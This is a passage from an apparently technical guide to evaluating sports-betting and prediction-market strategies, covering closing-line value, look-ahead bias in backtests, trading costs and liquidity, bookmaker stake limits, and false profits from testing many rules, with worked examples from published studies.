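If the bettor's own money caused the rise in implied probability, the bet may be no more likely to win than the original odds implied. For example, if a bookmaker mistakes an unskilled bettor for a skilled one and cuts the odds from 2.10 to 1.95 after the bet, other sportsbooks may copy the change. If the new price lasts, the bettor will have beaten the closing price at all of those sportsbooks without having any useful information. Other bettors will probably correct the price before the game in a busy market, such as an NBA moneyline, but the wrong price may last until the start in a quiet one.

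A bettor can also beat the close by predicting the public's mistakes. In Moskowitz's point spreads, someone who backed teams in good form at the opening price would have seen the line move their way by the close. The game results completely reversed that movement, so this bettor had positive closing-line value but no advantage, and would have lost the bookmaker's hold on average. Someone who bet against those teams at the close would have had a slight advantage before costs, but no closing-line value.

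In a thin market, the closing price may contain hardly any information. Miller and Davidow use the example of a bet on how many times a football team's backup running back will carry the ball. If the line has not moved by the start of the game, perhaps no other serious bettor looked at it, or perhaps several did and agreed with the bet, but the sportsbook does not move its lines in response to bets. An unchanged NFL point spread would be a bad sign for the bettor, because thousands of people had days to bet on it and saw no reason to move it.

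Even a respected closing price can become less accurate over time. The blog post *A view from the Pinnacle* tested betting on European soccer at other bookmakers when their closing odds were better than the fair odds implied by Pinnacle's closing odds. From the 2019–20 season onward, 23,418 such bets returned 3.5 percent, against an expected 4.3 percent. Almost all of the shortfall came after the start of the 2023–24 season, when 6,806 bets returned 1.9 percent, against an expected 4.2 percent. The post concludes that Pinnacle's closing odds are no longer a reliable predictor in these leagues.

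That conclusion is too strong. Even if all 6,806 bets had been at even money, the standard error of their average return would be 1.2 percentage points, and it would be larger at the longer odds common in soccer. The shortfall is therefore less than two standard errors, and the author chose the starting season after seeing where the results began to fall behind.

The post also mentions arbitrage betting as a possible cause, one that would affect closing-line value more generally. Arbitrage bettors guarantee themselves a profit by backing one result at a bookmaker with generous odds and covering the other results at Pinnacle. Their bets can move Pinnacle's odds even though the bettors have no opinion about the match. Pinnacle's odds on the covered results then become too short, and ordinary odds on those results elsewhere look like bargains.

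A lack of closing-line value does not prove a lack of skill either. Buchdahl points out that a bettor with a new forecasting model may know something that bookmakers do not yet take into account. If nobody else acts on it, the price will not move toward the bettor's forecast before the game. The bettor can then demonstrate skill only through results, which takes thousands of bets.

Results are also the only way to check whether a particular strategy is as profitable as its closing-line value implies. Buchdahl reports that nearly 20,000 bets chosen by his own method returned 3.4 percent, against the 4.0 percent he expected, a gap that luck could easily explain. Fifty bets can show that the market tends to move toward a bettor's selections, but checking whether those selections win as often as the closing price implies takes about as many bets as measuring the profit directly.

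## What the market price stands for in a backtest

A backtest runs a betting strategy or forecasting model over past games as if someone had used it at the time. Suppose a model makes its forecast for an NBA game at noon, a bettor acts on it a minute later, and the game starts at 7 p.m. The market price can play four roles in the backtest.

| Role | Use in the test | Suitable price in this example |
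|---|---|---|
| Input | Information for the model | Any price posted by noon |
| Entry price | Calculating what the bet pays | Odds on offer just after noon, with the margin left in |
| Benchmark | The forecast the model has to beat | Noon price, with the margin removed |
| Stand-in for the truth | Estimating how often the bet wins | Closing price, with the margin removed |

Many databases of past odds have only one or two prices per game, so testers may use the same price in several roles. Sometimes this is harmless. For example, the noon price can be both an input and the benchmark, because anyone could see it at noon. Other combinations make a backtest show profits that nobody could have earned or miss profits that were available.

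### Picking the side with the closing price

Suppose a game opens at 50 percent, with odds of 1.91 on each team, and one team's implied probability rises to 56 percent by the close. A tester who has both prices on file tells the program to back whichever team the closing price favors and to pay winning bets at the opening odds. If closing prices are calibrated, these teams win 56 percent of the time, and the average return is

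0.56 × 1.91 − 1 = +7.0 percent

Nobody could have earned this return, because the opening odds were no longer available by the time the closing price existed. The table compares it with the returns on two bets that were possible. The table assumes that the bookmaker's margin stays the same and that proportional scaling is the right way to remove it.

| Bet | Odds | Win rate | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
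| Team favored at the close, at opening odds | 1.91 | 56% | +7.0% |
| Either team, at opening odds | 1.91 | 50% | −4.5% |
| Team favored at the close, at closing odds | 1.705 | 56% | −4.5% |

*The Corporate Bond Factor Replication Crisis* (2026), a finance paper about the same mistake in bond research, defines look-ahead bias as the return a study reports minus the return an investor could have achieved. By that definition, the bias here is 11.5 percentage points.

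Checking the bets against actual results does not expose the error, because the chosen teams do win 56 percent of the time. Adding more games only makes the false profit look more certain. The break-even rate at odds of 1.91 is 52.4 percent, so any price move of more than 2.4 points from 50 percent produces a false profit. NBA prices on Kalshi typically move by five to seven points in the last day, and a seven-point move would produce a false return of 8.9 percent.

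Testers usually make this mistake less openly, through the model's inputs. A team's win rate "for the season" may include games played after the bet. A list of starting players may come from the announcement half an hour before tipoff, while the bet uses the morning's odds. Splitting the data at random causes a similar problem. A model trained on a random half of a season's games may learn from March results that a team had collapsed, and then "predict" that team's losses in January.

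*Agentic Trading* (2026), a paper on AI systems that trade, warns that a model can look strong when tested on a random split of the data but much weaker when it forecasts later events from earlier ones. The paper recommends walk-forward validation, which means training on the past, testing on the period that follows, and repeating this while moving forward in time.

Data-cleaning rules can also use future information. The bond paper found that researchers removed extreme returns with cutoffs calculated from the whole sample, including later months. A betting study does the same if it drops "implausible" odds using an average from all its seasons. A cutoff calculated only from earlier games avoids the problem.

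In pooled betting on horse races, even the bettor does not know the entry price when placing the bet. The Japan Racing Association keeps 20 percent of the money bet on which horse will win and divides the rest among those who picked the winner, so the odds are final only when betting closes. In *Are Final Market Prices Sufficient for Information Aggregation?*, Hanyu, Ishii and colleagues (2025) studied the odds in the association's races from 2004 to 2023. Nearly half of the money was bet in the last five minutes. Bets on horses whose odds shortened in those minutes returned more than bets on other horses with similar final odds. At the median odds of 25.5, a 10 percent fall in the odds was associated with a return about 3.5 yen higher per 100 yen staked.

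A backtest can sort horses by this late movement, but a bettor has to bet before the movement is complete. In this case, ignoring that would not produce a false profit in most races, because 3.5 yen is much less than the 20 yen that the association keeps.

### A test that no strategy can pass

The opposite error is to use the closing price both as the entry price and as the true probability. If p is the closing probability after proportional scaling and S is the sum of the two raw probabilities, the closing odds are 1/(pS). The average return is then

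p × 1/(pS) − 1 = 1/S − 1

The probability cancels out, so every bet loses the bookmaker's hold, whichever team the strategy picks. At odds of 1.91 on both teams, S is 1.047 and every bet loses 4.5 percent. With other methods of removing the margin, the loss varies with the odds, but every bet still loses.

Suppose a strategy finds teams that win 60 percent of the time when their closing prices imply a 56 percent chance. Betting on them at closing odds of 1.705 returns 2.3 percent on average, yet this test would show a loss of 4.5 percent. The test assumes that the strategy has no skill, so the loss is not evidence of a lack of skill.

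Settling the bets on game results avoids the error. Closing-line value is quicker and also avoids it, provided the bet was placed before the close and the strategy chose the bet without using the closing line.

### Comparing forecasts from different times

A model can also appear to beat the market because its inputs are newer than the market price it is compared with. A model that only copied Kalshi's closing prices for NBA games would beat the previous day's prices by 0.005 in Brier score, a large gap for this field.

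Young (2026), in *OpenMarket*, avoided this when testing a model on Polymarket contracts on whether the price of Bitcoin would be above or below a reference level at the end of a 15-minute window. The model used 43 measures of trading on Polymarket and on Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. Young took the benchmark, the midpoint of Polymarket's bid and ask, at the same moment as the model's inputs.

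The walk-forward test covered 559 periods, and the model trained only on data from before each one. The model's Brier score was 0.165, against 0.163 for the midpoint. Simulated trades lost 11.6 percent of the stake per attempt, after a 1 percent fee and a 0.5 percent allowance for getting a worse price than quoted. Young had hoped to trade on the model, but published the data and the negative result instead.

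### When a prediction market "closes"

On a prediction market, trading continues during the game, so the last price before the contract closes is usually about 99 cents for the winner and one cent for the loser.

A tester who mistakes prices from the end of a game for pre-game closing prices will find the market's forecasts almost perfect. If the test also uses those prices to choose a side and buys at an opening price of 50 cents, it will appear to double its money on every game. Those results are obviously wrong. A price from ten minutes after tipoff is more likely to mislead, because it reflects only a little information about the result and so produces a false profit that is believable.

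Neither the closing time nor the expected expiration time in Kalshi's records is the tipoff time. According to Kalshi's developer page *Market Lifecycle*, the closing time is when trading stops, and the exchange may set it far in the future in case the game has to be rescheduled. The expected expiration time is typically a few hours after the scheduled start. Kalshi can also change the closing time later, for example when it closes a market early, so a downloaded record may show a closing time that nobody could have seen before the game.

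Counting backward from the close is an unreliable way to find a pre-game price too. In Moshrefi's Kalshi data, markets close when the game ends, so for a typical 139-minute NBA game, a price from two hours before the close comes from about 19 minutes after tipoff.

Similar-looking fields can mean different things on different exchanges. Jia and colleagues reproduce the Polymarket record for the contract on Donald Trump winning the 2024 election. Its listed end time is noon Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) on November 5, which was early morning on election day in the United States, and the contract settled on November 6. A price from just before that end time is therefore a forecast, unlike a price from just before Kalshi's closing time, which is close to a result.

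Time zones cause the same trouble. A game that starts at 7 p.m. in New York in January starts at midnight UTC. A program that reads that midnight as New York time places the tipoff five hours late, so its price from "an hour before the game" comes from four hours after the real tipoff, when the game is over.

The safest method is to take the start time from a source outside the exchange, as Angelini and De Angelis did with the NBA's play-by-play record, and discard all later data. Jia and co-authors kept only trades made before the actual start, dropped markets with unreliable game times, and required the last remaining trade to be within six hours of tipoff. For its soccer matches, *LLM-SoccerArena* requested the latest snapshot of bookmakers' odds taken at least one second before kickoff.

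The Brier score is a rough check on whether prices were recorded before the game. Pre-game NBA prices score about 0.20, so a large set of supposed closing prices that scores well below 0.19 probably includes some from after tipoff.

### Prices nobody can trade at

A consensus price is a calculation, and no bookmaker has to offer it. In the earlier example with three bookmakers, the average probability for the Chargers was 36.3 percent, which corresponds to fair odds of 2.755, but the bookmakers offered 2.75, 2.65 and 2.55. If 36.3 percent is the true probability, a bet on the Chargers loses an average of 0.2 percent of the stake at 2.75, 3.8 percent at 2.65 and 7.4 percent at 2.55.

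| Entry price | Odds | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus, margin removed | 2.755 | 0% |
| Best bookmaker | 2.75 | −0.2% |
| Middle bookmaker | 2.65 | −3.8% |
| Worst bookmaker | 2.55 | −7.4% |

A backtest that enters at the consensus price assumes that betting has no transaction costs. One that always takes the best odds assumes that the bettor has an account with every bookmaker quoted and that each quote is still available when the bet arrives.

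Ramirez, Reade and Singleton reported in *Betting on a Buzz* (2023) that they could make money on women's tennis by backing players whose Wikipedia pages had been getting unusually many views. Clegg and Cartlidge repeated the analysis with the same data in *Not feeling the buzz* (2023). With the best odds from 40 to 60 bookmakers, the average margin was −0.24 percent, so someone who backed both players in every match would have made a small profit without any forecast. The strategy's return of 3.05 percent on 2,350 bets benefited from that advantage. Ramirez, Reade and Singleton had cautioned that a bettor cannot normally get the best odds just before a match.

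They also reported returns at the odds of a single bookmaker, Bet365, which is much closer to what one customer could get. Those returns depended on a mistake in the data. For Polona Hercog's match against Misaki Doi in March 2019, the database listed Bet365's odds on Hercog as 5.50, although it gave the highest odds from any bookmaker as 2.10 and the average as 1.85.

The strategy used the Kelly criterion, a formula that stakes a larger share of the bankroll when the apparent advantage is larger:

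share staked = p − (1 − p)/b

Here p is the model's probability and b is the profit on a winning one-dollar bet. The rule staked 39.3 percent of the bankroll on Hercog, who won, at odds of 5.50, which implies that the model gave her about a 50 percent chance. At odds of 1.85, the same probability would have led to no bet.

| Strategy | Bets | Return with the Hercog bet | Return without it |
|---|---|---|---|
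| Main model | 312 | +17.3% | −7.4% |
| Model without player rankings | 276 | +28.8% | −6.3% |
| Model without rankings, even matches only | 263 | +29.4% | +12.4% |

The last strategy still looked better than luck after the correction, but it made no further profit between 2020 and 2023. Clegg and Cartlidge recommend deleting any match in which one bookmaker's odds are higher than the best recorded odds. This check uses only prices from the same moment, so it adds no look-ahead bias.

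Wrong quotes distort a backtest out of proportion to their number, because a strategy that looks for mispriced bets tends to select them. It bets heavily when an error makes the odds too long and doesn't bet when an error makes them too short. Outdated quotes have the same effect. If two bookmakers have cut their odds after an injury and a third has not, the third appears to offer a bargain, but a customer who tried to take it might find it gone.

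Prediction markets have a similar problem. Suppose the bid for the Chargers is 35 cents, the ask is 37 cents and their true chance of winning is 38 percent.

| Price paid per contract | Average return |
|---|---|
| 36 cents (midpoint) | +5.6% |
| 37 cents (ask) | +2.7% |
| 38 cents (ask plus a one-cent fee) | 0% |

Larger orders cost more per contract. If sellers offer only 100 contracts at 37 cents, another 400 at 39 and the next 500 at 42, a buyer of 1,000 contracts pays an average of 40.3 cents and loses money on average even before fees. The price history would still show a market trading at about 37 cents.

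*An Empirical Analysis of Arbitrage and Insider Trading on Polymarket NBA Markets* (Yang, 2026) reports averages showing that trading on Polymarket's NBA games is heavily concentrated in the moneyline.

| Type of market | Markets | Average trades per market | Average volume per market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moneyline, full game | 176 | 10,412 | $1,427,318 |
| Point spread, full game | 769 | 367 | $53,391 |
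| Total points, full game | 1,162 | 186 | $18,765 |
| Individual players' statistics | 5,074 | 13 | $253 |

A backtest that bets $1,000 on a player's statistics assumes an order about four times as large as the entire volume of the average market of that kind. The same order would be less than a thousandth of the average moneyline market's volume.

Yang also used snapshots of the outstanding offers to measure how long opportunities for riskless profit lasted within a single market, for example when both outcomes together cost less than a dollar. The median opportunity lasted 3.6 seconds. According to Polymarket's help page *Limit Orders*, the exchange waits three seconds before executing sports-market orders that would otherwise trade immediately, and is testing a one-second delay for the NBA and MLB. A backtest on prices recorded once a minute would often count a riskless profit as available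 long after it had gone.

Waiting for a better price does not avoid these problems. A limit order trades only at the customer's price or better, and a bid of 35 cents may not fill even when someone trades at 35, because other customers may be ahead in the queue. It may also fill only in part. The order is most likely to fill when bad news about the team has sellers in a hurry, so the bets that fill are worse than those that don't. A backtest that assumes every order fills therefore overstates the return.

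A buyer who leaves an order open near tipoff also risks trading with someone who is already watching the game. Polymarket cancels open orders at the official start time, but it warns on its help page that start times can shift and orders may not be cleared.

### Betting against the consensus with real money

Kaunitz, Zhong and Kreiner (2017), in *Beating the bookies with their own numbers*, tested a soccer betting strategy in simulation and then with real bets. They used the average of bookmakers' odds as the forecast, rather than trying to forecast matches better than the bookmakers, and bet when one bookmaker's odds were much better than the average.

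They first checked the consensus on 479,440 matches from 2005 to 2015, using closing odds from up to 32 bookmakers. Home teams won about 3.4 percentage points less often than one divided by the average odds, because those raw probabilities include the margin. The gap was 3.7 points for away teams and 5.7 for draws. The researchers then bet on an outcome when

best odds > 1 / (1/average odds − 0.05)

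If the average odds on a home win are 2.00, the raw probability is 50 percent and the threshold is 1/0.45, or 2.22. The home team's estimated true chance of winning is 46.6 percent, so a bet at 2.22 has an expected return of about 3.6 percent.

This rule uses the consensus as both its input and its estimate of the true probability, and the best odds as the entry price. The researchers settled the bets with match results, so the test's answer was not fixed in advance. The study had four stages.

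| Stage | Period | Odds | Bets | Reported return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | January 2005 to June 2015 | Closing | 56,435 | +3.5% |
| Simulation | September 2015 to February 2016 | One to five hours before the match | 6,994 | +9.9% |
| Paper bets | March to April 2016 | Checked on the bookmaker's site | 407 | +5.5% |
| Real bets of $50 | April to September 2016 | Accepted by the bookmaker | 265 | +8.5% |

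The simulation on closing odds is the weakest evidence, despite its size. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can reliably bet at the closing odds. They also tried thresholds from 0.01 to 0.10 on past matches and kept 0.05 because it did best, and trying many rules can produce a profit by chance. The bets won 44.4 percent of the time, about seven standard errors below the 45.9 percent the consensus implied. The consensus apparently overestimated the chances of the bets that looked like bargains, perhaps because the bookmaker offering the long odds sometimes had information the others lacked or because some quotes were wrong.

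The simulation on earlier odds is more convincing because it used new matches and odds recorded minute by minute, and its bets won slightly more often than the consensus implied. The right baseline for its return is the 0.2 percent that random bets at the best available odds gained in this period. Picking the best odds from 32 bookmakers was enough to cancel the margin, even without the strategy.

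When the researchers made paper bets, they found a problem that the simulations could not show. About 30 percent of the odds on their screen had already changed on the bookmakers' websites. They reran the simulation after deleting 30 percent of the matches at random, and it remained profitable. But quotes do not disappear at random, because bookmakers correct their worst mistakes fastest. If the missing 30 percent of bets had returned 25 percent on average, the remaining bets would have returned only 3.4 percent instead of 9.9.

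The real bets earned $957.50, which is a 7.2 percent return if every stake was $50. The reported return was 8.5 percent, which would fit an average stake of about $42.50. That is plausible because bookmakers had cut some of the stakes. The paper and real bets together returned 6.2 percent on 672 bets, with a standard error of roughly 4.4 percentage points. The researchers calculated a p-value of 0.089 against random betting, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The real results are therefore consistent with the simulations, but they would also be unsurprising if the strategy had no advantage.

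A few months after the real betting began, bookmakers started to limit the accounts. Some inspected bets by hand before accepting them, and many refused bets or allowed only smaller stakes. The paper shows four examples of the maximum stakes allowed.

| Bookmaker | Largest stake allowed |
|---|---|
| William Hill | 2,428 yen (about $24) |
| Interwetten | 11.11 Canadian dollars |
| Betway | $10.45 |
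| Sportingbet | $1.25 |

If every bet had been limited to $1.25, the same results would have earned about $24 over five months. The researchers stopped betting. Another bookmaker, Doxxbet, closed its site to customers while it still held 90 euros of the researchers' money. No odds database records that kind of risk.

Kaunitz and colleagues conclude that the soccer betting market is inefficient and that bookmakers compensate by turning away winners. Bookmakers do limit customers, but this does not prove that the strategy would have kept winning, since a bookmaker can recognize a customer who takes only outlying odds long before it knows whether the customer is ahead. The limits do mean that no customer could have bet the way a backtest with unlimited stakes at 32 bookmakers assumes. A more realistic backtest would cap the stake at each bookmaker and assume that accounts lose access after some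 number of bets.

### A test that keeps the roles apart

Jia and his co-authors tested a trading strategy on Polymarket's NBA contracts with a separate answer for almost every role.

| Role | In the Polymarket test |
|---|---|
| Input | Market data from up to six hours before tipoff |
| Benchmark | The market probability at the same moment |
| Entry price | Actual later trades after a 60-second delay, plus one cent per contract |
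| Truth | The result of the game |

The model started from the current price and learned only an adjustment to it, based on recent price moves, trading volume, the balance of buying and selling, the amount on offer and the activity of traders' accounts. If these inputs did not improve on the price, the adjustment would be zero.

The researchers split the games by date. They trained the model on games from early 2025, chose between versions using games from late 2025 (the validation period), then froze the strategy and ran it on the 2026 games. The version that does best in validation has probably also been lucky there, and only games that played no part in the choice can show how much was luck.

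The delay and the costs make the simulated trades harder to profit from. Most of the short-lived pricing errors in Yang's data disappear within the 60-second delay. The one-cent charge is 2 percent of the stake on a 50-cent contract and 10 percent on a 10-cent contract, so it reduces returns most on longshots. The test also capped the strategy's share of trading volume, so the strategy could not buy unlimited amounts at a price where only a few dollars had traded.

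The strategy made a profit in the validation period, but the 95 percent confidence interval for that profit included zero. In 2026 it lost money. The paper reports no lasting advantage from the signals it tested. A tester who had used the midpoint as the entry price and stopped at the end of 2025 might well have reported a successful strategy.

The design still has gaps. A recorded trade shows that someone bought at that price, but a second buyer might not have been able to. Some trades were sales at the bid, when a buyer would have paid the ask. Adding one cent to the recorded price covers the difference in a busy moneyline market but not in a thin one. These gaps would mostly make the strategy look better than it was, so they do not explain the loss.

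By contrast, the 60-second delay could make the backtest miss a real profit for a trader who reacts within a second or two. Deciding six hours before tipoff also leaves out the last line-up news. The 2026 loss is therefore good evidence against these signals six hours before tipoff, but little evidence either way about faster trading closer to the game.

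## How testing many rules produces false profits

A backtest can use the right price for each purpose and still show a profit that will not last. If a tester tries enough betting rules on the same past games, some will make money by luck, and the tester is likely to report those.

### The best of 100 worthless rules

Suppose a tester tries 100 rules, and each picks 500 bets at decimal odds of 1.91 on teams with exactly a 50 percent chance of winning. The average return is −4.5 percent, as in earlier examples at these odds.

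A single bet returns either +91 or −100 percent, so the standard deviation is 95.5 percent. Over 500 bets, the standard error of a rule's average return is

95.5 / √500 = 4.3 percentage points

A worthless rule therefore shows a profit if its luck is a little more than one standard error better than average, and about 15 of the 100 rules will manage that. The luckiest of 100 independent rules is typically 2.5 standard errors above average, so its expected return is

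−4.5 + 2.5 × 4.3 = about +6 percent

That rule will have won about 278 of its 500 bets. Someone who saw only this rule would calculate that 500 coin tosses do that well less than 1 percent of the time. Its expected return over the next 500 bets is still −4.5 percent.

The table shows the expected return of the best rule for other numbers of rules and bets.

| Worthless rules tried | 500 bets each | 2,000 bets each | 10,000 bets each |
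|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.5% | −4.5% | −4.5% |
| 10 | +2.1% | −1.2% | −3.0% |
| 100 | +6.2% | +0.9% | −2.1% |
| 1,000 | +9.3% | +2.4% | −1.4% |

Using larger samples protects against false profits better than testing fewer rules. The best result is also less extreme when the rules pick many of the same bets. If the returns of any two rules have a correlation of 0.5, the best of 100 rules shows a return of about +3 percent.

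Testers can reach 100 rules without noticing, because each cutoff they try is a separate rule. Paul and Weinbach tested bets on NBA home underdogs from 1995 to 2002 at ten cutoffs, from teams getting more than 8.5 points to teams getting more than 13. The win rate against the spread rose from 54.5 percent at the lowest cutoff to 72.5 percent at the highest. The 72.5 percent figure comes from only 40 games, which are also included in the other nine results.

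### Forty years of published rules

In *Efficient Spread Betting Markets*, Vandenbruaene, De Ceuster and Annaert (2022) collected 628 tests of simple point-spread rules from 46 papers. They counted a rule as profitable if betting either on or against the chosen teams won more than 52.4 percent of the time.

| Result | Tests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Profitable in its own sample | 324 | 52% |
| Win rate differs from 50% by the usual test | 113 | 18% |
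| Win rate differs from 50% by more than 3 standard errors | 17 | 3% |
| Significantly profitable by the usual test | 45 | 7% |
| Profitable by more than 3 standard errors | 0 | 0% |

Chance could explain the first row, since about half the tests would look profitable in one direction or the other if every rule were worthless and each test covered 200 games. The second row is more than chance alone would produce, and some of it is probably real. Underdogs, for example, covered the spread more than half the time in 20 of 22 tests, but rarely by enough to overcome the bookmaker's margin.

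The 7 percent in the fourth row is harder to interpret, because journals are more likely to publish striking results. Vandenbruaene and his co-authors found far fewer tests with results close to 50 percent than chance would produce, which suggests that many failures went unpublished. Three papers supplied 40 percent of the significantly profitable rules.

Two rules came close to changing the zero in the last row. Betting on home teams in Monday night NFL games from 1976 to 1996 was profitable by 2.997 standard errors, and one of the NBA home underdog rules by 2.991. Neither meets the stricter thresholds that the review calculates for a search of this size, the lowest of which is 3.23.

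Some of the most impressive rules failed when researchers tested them on other games. In one study, NFL home underdogs in the playoffs covered the spread in 14 of 19 games. In a second study, which used games outside the first sample, they covered in 7 of 17.

### Fourteen seasons of European soccer

*Short and long-term biases in European football pre-game betting markets* (Winkelmann, Ötting and Deutscher, 2020) tested well-known rules on 25,564 matches in the top divisions of five countries, from 2005/06 to 2018/19. Several rules concern promoted clubs, which have just moved up from a lower division and are hard to judge. The table shows the return on three of the six rules over all 14 seasons.

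| League | Promoted clubs, away | Home clubs against promoted clubs | Clubs with by far the larger crowds |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | −21.7% | +4.4% | +2.6% |
| France | −16.7% | −7.1% | −1.6% |
| Germany | +6.3% | −9.8% | +0.5% |
| Italy | −20.4% | −4.4% | +4.0% |
| Spain | −2.1% | −2.0% | −2.8% |

Six of the 30 combinations of rule and league made a profit, and the researchers concluded that some profitable strategies had lasted for the whole period. Returns varied widely from season to season. For example, bets on promoted English clubs in away matches returned 55.7 percent in 2010/11 and lost 45.9 percent two seasons later, on only about 50 bets a season.

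Four months later, the same researchers replaced the paper with *Betting Market Inefficiencies in European Football* (2020), which added a simulation of an efficient market. They changed their conclusion, finding that the number of seasons with apparent inefficiencies barely exceeded what an efficient market would produce by chance.

*Are Betting Markets Inefficient?* (Winkelmann, Ötting and colleagues, 2024) uses simulations to estimate how often an efficient market looks inefficient for a season and how often a small sample hides a real inefficiency. In the simulations, significant effects in single seasons were likely even when the market was fully efficient. In the real data, inefficiencies appeared in some seasons but did not persist or recur systematically across leagues. *Integrity at Stake* (Winkelmann, Vienken and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on match-fixing, again describes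 the inefficiencies as barely more frequent than chance would produce.

The season-by-season regressions for England in the August 2020 paper show the same thing. They include 11 variables besides the price in each of 14 seasons, which gives 154 estimates. At the 5 percent level, chance alone should make about 7.7 of them significant, and 8 are. At the 10 percent level, it should make about 15.4 significant, and 15 are. This match is closer than we should expect, because some of the variables are strongly related.

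But tests on single seasons also often miss a lasting bias. Suppose home teams' true chance of winning was three percentage points higher than their prices implied in every season. With 380 matches, the standard error is about 2.6 points, so a test at the 5 percent level would detect the bias only about 22 percent of the time, or in about three of 14 seasons. Researchers might then conclude that a small, steady bias comes and goes. The English home effect was also significant in three seasons, but a steady bias does not explain this well, because the estimates fluctuated around zero after 2010/11.

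### NFL home underdogs

Betting on NFL home underdogs has a stronger record than most rules, but its results later weakened. Gray and Gray (1997), in *Testing Market Efficiency*, studied the 1976 to 1994 seasons with a probit model, a regression that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no result. Strategies that bet only when the model gave a high chance of success made significant profits on the games used to build them. Some also made money on games the researchers had set aside, but others gave inconsistent results.

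Betting on every home underdog won 54.6 percent of about 1,300 bets, a return of roughly 4 percent at −110. The win rate was more than three standard errors above 50 percent but only 1.6 above break-even. Gray and Gray also tracked the rule season by season and found that its advantage shrank. Vandenbruaene and colleagues collected later results for the rule from other studies. The numbers of games are estimates based on the reported test statistics.

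| NFL seasons | Home underdog games | Covered the spread | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1987 | 1,110 | 55.6% | 1.5 |
| 1976–1994 | 1,310 | 54.6% | 1.4 |
| 1981–2004 | 1,710 | 53.0% | 1.2 |
| 2002–2009 | 600 | 51.2% | 2.0 |
| 2003–2016 | 1,100 | 48.5% | 1.5 |

A betting advantage can disappear because the original profit was luck, because bookmakers adapted, or because the sport itself changed. *Comparing Two Methods for Testing the Efficiency of Sports Betting Markets* (Hegarty and Whelan, 2024) gives the first two reasons.

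Suppose home underdogs received six points on average and lost by five in the years when the rule worked. If the profit was luck, their expected losing margin was six points all along, and later losses should average about that. If the market learned, they still lose by five but now receive only five points. If the league changed, perhaps because home advantage shrank, they still receive six points but now lose by six. Win rates against the spread fall to 50 percent in all three cases, so identifying the cause requires recording average spreads and average scores separately.

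Luck probably does not fully explain the decline in the win rate of NFL home underdogs. The first and last rows of the table have no seasons in common, and their win rates differ by 7.1 points, more than three standard errors. Luck probably inflated the early figure somewhat, because researchers pay attention to rules with good records. The win rates do not show whether the market corrected its prices or the league changed, or whether the decline was gradual, because overlapping periods would make even a sudden drop look gradual.

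Researchers also disagree about why the home-underdog bias existed. Dare and Dennis thought bettors underestimated how much home underdogs would score. Humphreys, Paul and Weinbach, in *Bettor Biases and the ‘Home-Underdog’ Bias in the NFL*, found contradictory results in newer data and pointed instead to bettors' habit of backing the best teams.

Luck is a plausible explanation for the profit of the tennis strategy based on Wikipedia views. Clegg and Cartlidge re-estimated the strategy's model on matches from February 2020 to August 2023 and found that the effect of Wikipedia views on pricing errors was 0.001, with a standard error of 0.004. They suggest that the market may have become more efficient. But one wrong odds quote had produced much of the original profit, so there may have been little inefficiency to begin with.

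### Remedies and their limits

A tester who writes down the rule, odds source, cutoffs and method of removing the margin before looking at the results cannot choose the most profitable version afterward. This does not help if the rule came from someone else's search of the same games. A convincing reason for the rule is also weak protection, because opposite rules can both have one. Bettors might be slow to notice that a team has improved, which is a reason to back teams on winning streaks, or they might overreact to the streak, which is a reason to bet against them.

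Another remedy is to hold out a period and use it once, as Jia and colleagues did when they froze their Polymarket strategy before running it on the 2026 games. But a worthless rule still has a 15 percent chance of a profit on 500 held-out bets. If the tester's ten best rules are all worthless, there is about an 80 percent chance that at least one makes a profit in the held-out period. A rule that truly wins 55 percent of its bets, for an average return of 5 percent, would lose money over 500 bets about 12 percent of the time. Once the tester has seen the result and adjusted the rule, the held-out period is no longer a new test.

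The Bonferroni correction, the simplest adjustment for the number of rules tried, divides the significance level by that number. With 100 rules, the 5 percent level becomes 0.05 percent. A rule with 500 bets must then win 59.7 percent of them, for a return of 14 percent, to count as significantly profitable. This makes false profits rare but real ones harder to detect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rule that wins 55 percent of the time, a tester needs about 6,100 bets, compared with 2,200 at the 5 percent level.

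The correction also requires counting every rule tested, including those the tester dropped and forgot. The threshold rises slowly with the number of rules. Vandenbruaene and his co-authors calculate that a two-sided test needs about 3 standard errors for 20 rules, 3.44 for 85 and 3.95 for 628. Overlapping rules make the correction too strict, so the researchers also applied it to a smaller set of 85 tests with less overlap.

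A tester can get new games without waiting for them by trying a rule in another league. Backing promoted clubs in away matches made 6.3 percent in Germany but lost money in the other four countries, which is a good reason to distrust the German profit. The losses don't prove that the profit was false, because a bias can be local. Trying a rule in five leagues and reporting only the best result makes the search five times larger.

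A confidence interval shows how uncertain a return is, but an ordinary one does not account for the number of rules tested. The best of the 100 worthless rules returned +6.2 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about −2 to +15 percent, which excludes its true return of −4.5 percent. A Bonferroni correction for 100 rules widens the interval to about −9 to +21 percent.

### Estimating the probability of overfitting

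A rule is overfitted if its success comes from quirks of the past data. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2017) argue in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* that holding out one period tends to be unreliable for investment backtests. They propose splitting the data in half in many ways and checking whether the rule that does best on one half also does well on the other. This tests the process used to choose the rule.

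The tester records the return of every rule in every period, then divides the periods into an even number of blocks. The *pbo* function in the fynance software uses 16 blocks by default, which gives 12,870 ways to choose eight. For each choice, the program finds the best rule in the chosen half and ranks it among all the rules in the other half. The probability of overfitting is the share of splits in which that rule falls below the median in the other half.

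To calculate this share, the program converts the winner's rank into a fraction r, where values near one are good, and then into

λ = ln(r / (1 − r))

A negative λ means that the winner ranked below the middle in the other half of the data. If the winner among 100 rules ranks 20th from the bottom there, r is 20/101 and λ is −1.4. When all the rules are worthless, the winner's rank in the other half is luck, and the expected probability of overfitting is about 50 percent.

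The winning rule can lose money even when the probability of overfitting is low. If bets on favorites lose 4 percent and bets on underdogs lose 8 percent in every season, betting on favorites is the better rule in both halves of every split. The probability of overfitting is then zero, although both rules lose money. The tester also has to check the winning rule's return, after the bookmaker's margin, in the half that was not used to select it.

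The calculation also needs the results of every rule tried. If a tester deletes 90 failures and enters only the ten best rules, the calculation leaves out most of the search.

Finally, the method mixes early and late seasons, so it can fail to detect that an advantage has disappeared. Most splits of the NFL seasons from 1973 to 2016 would put some of the good years for home underdogs in each half, so the rule could look reliable even though it had stopped working years before the data ended.

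## Statistical models and AI forecasters measured against the price

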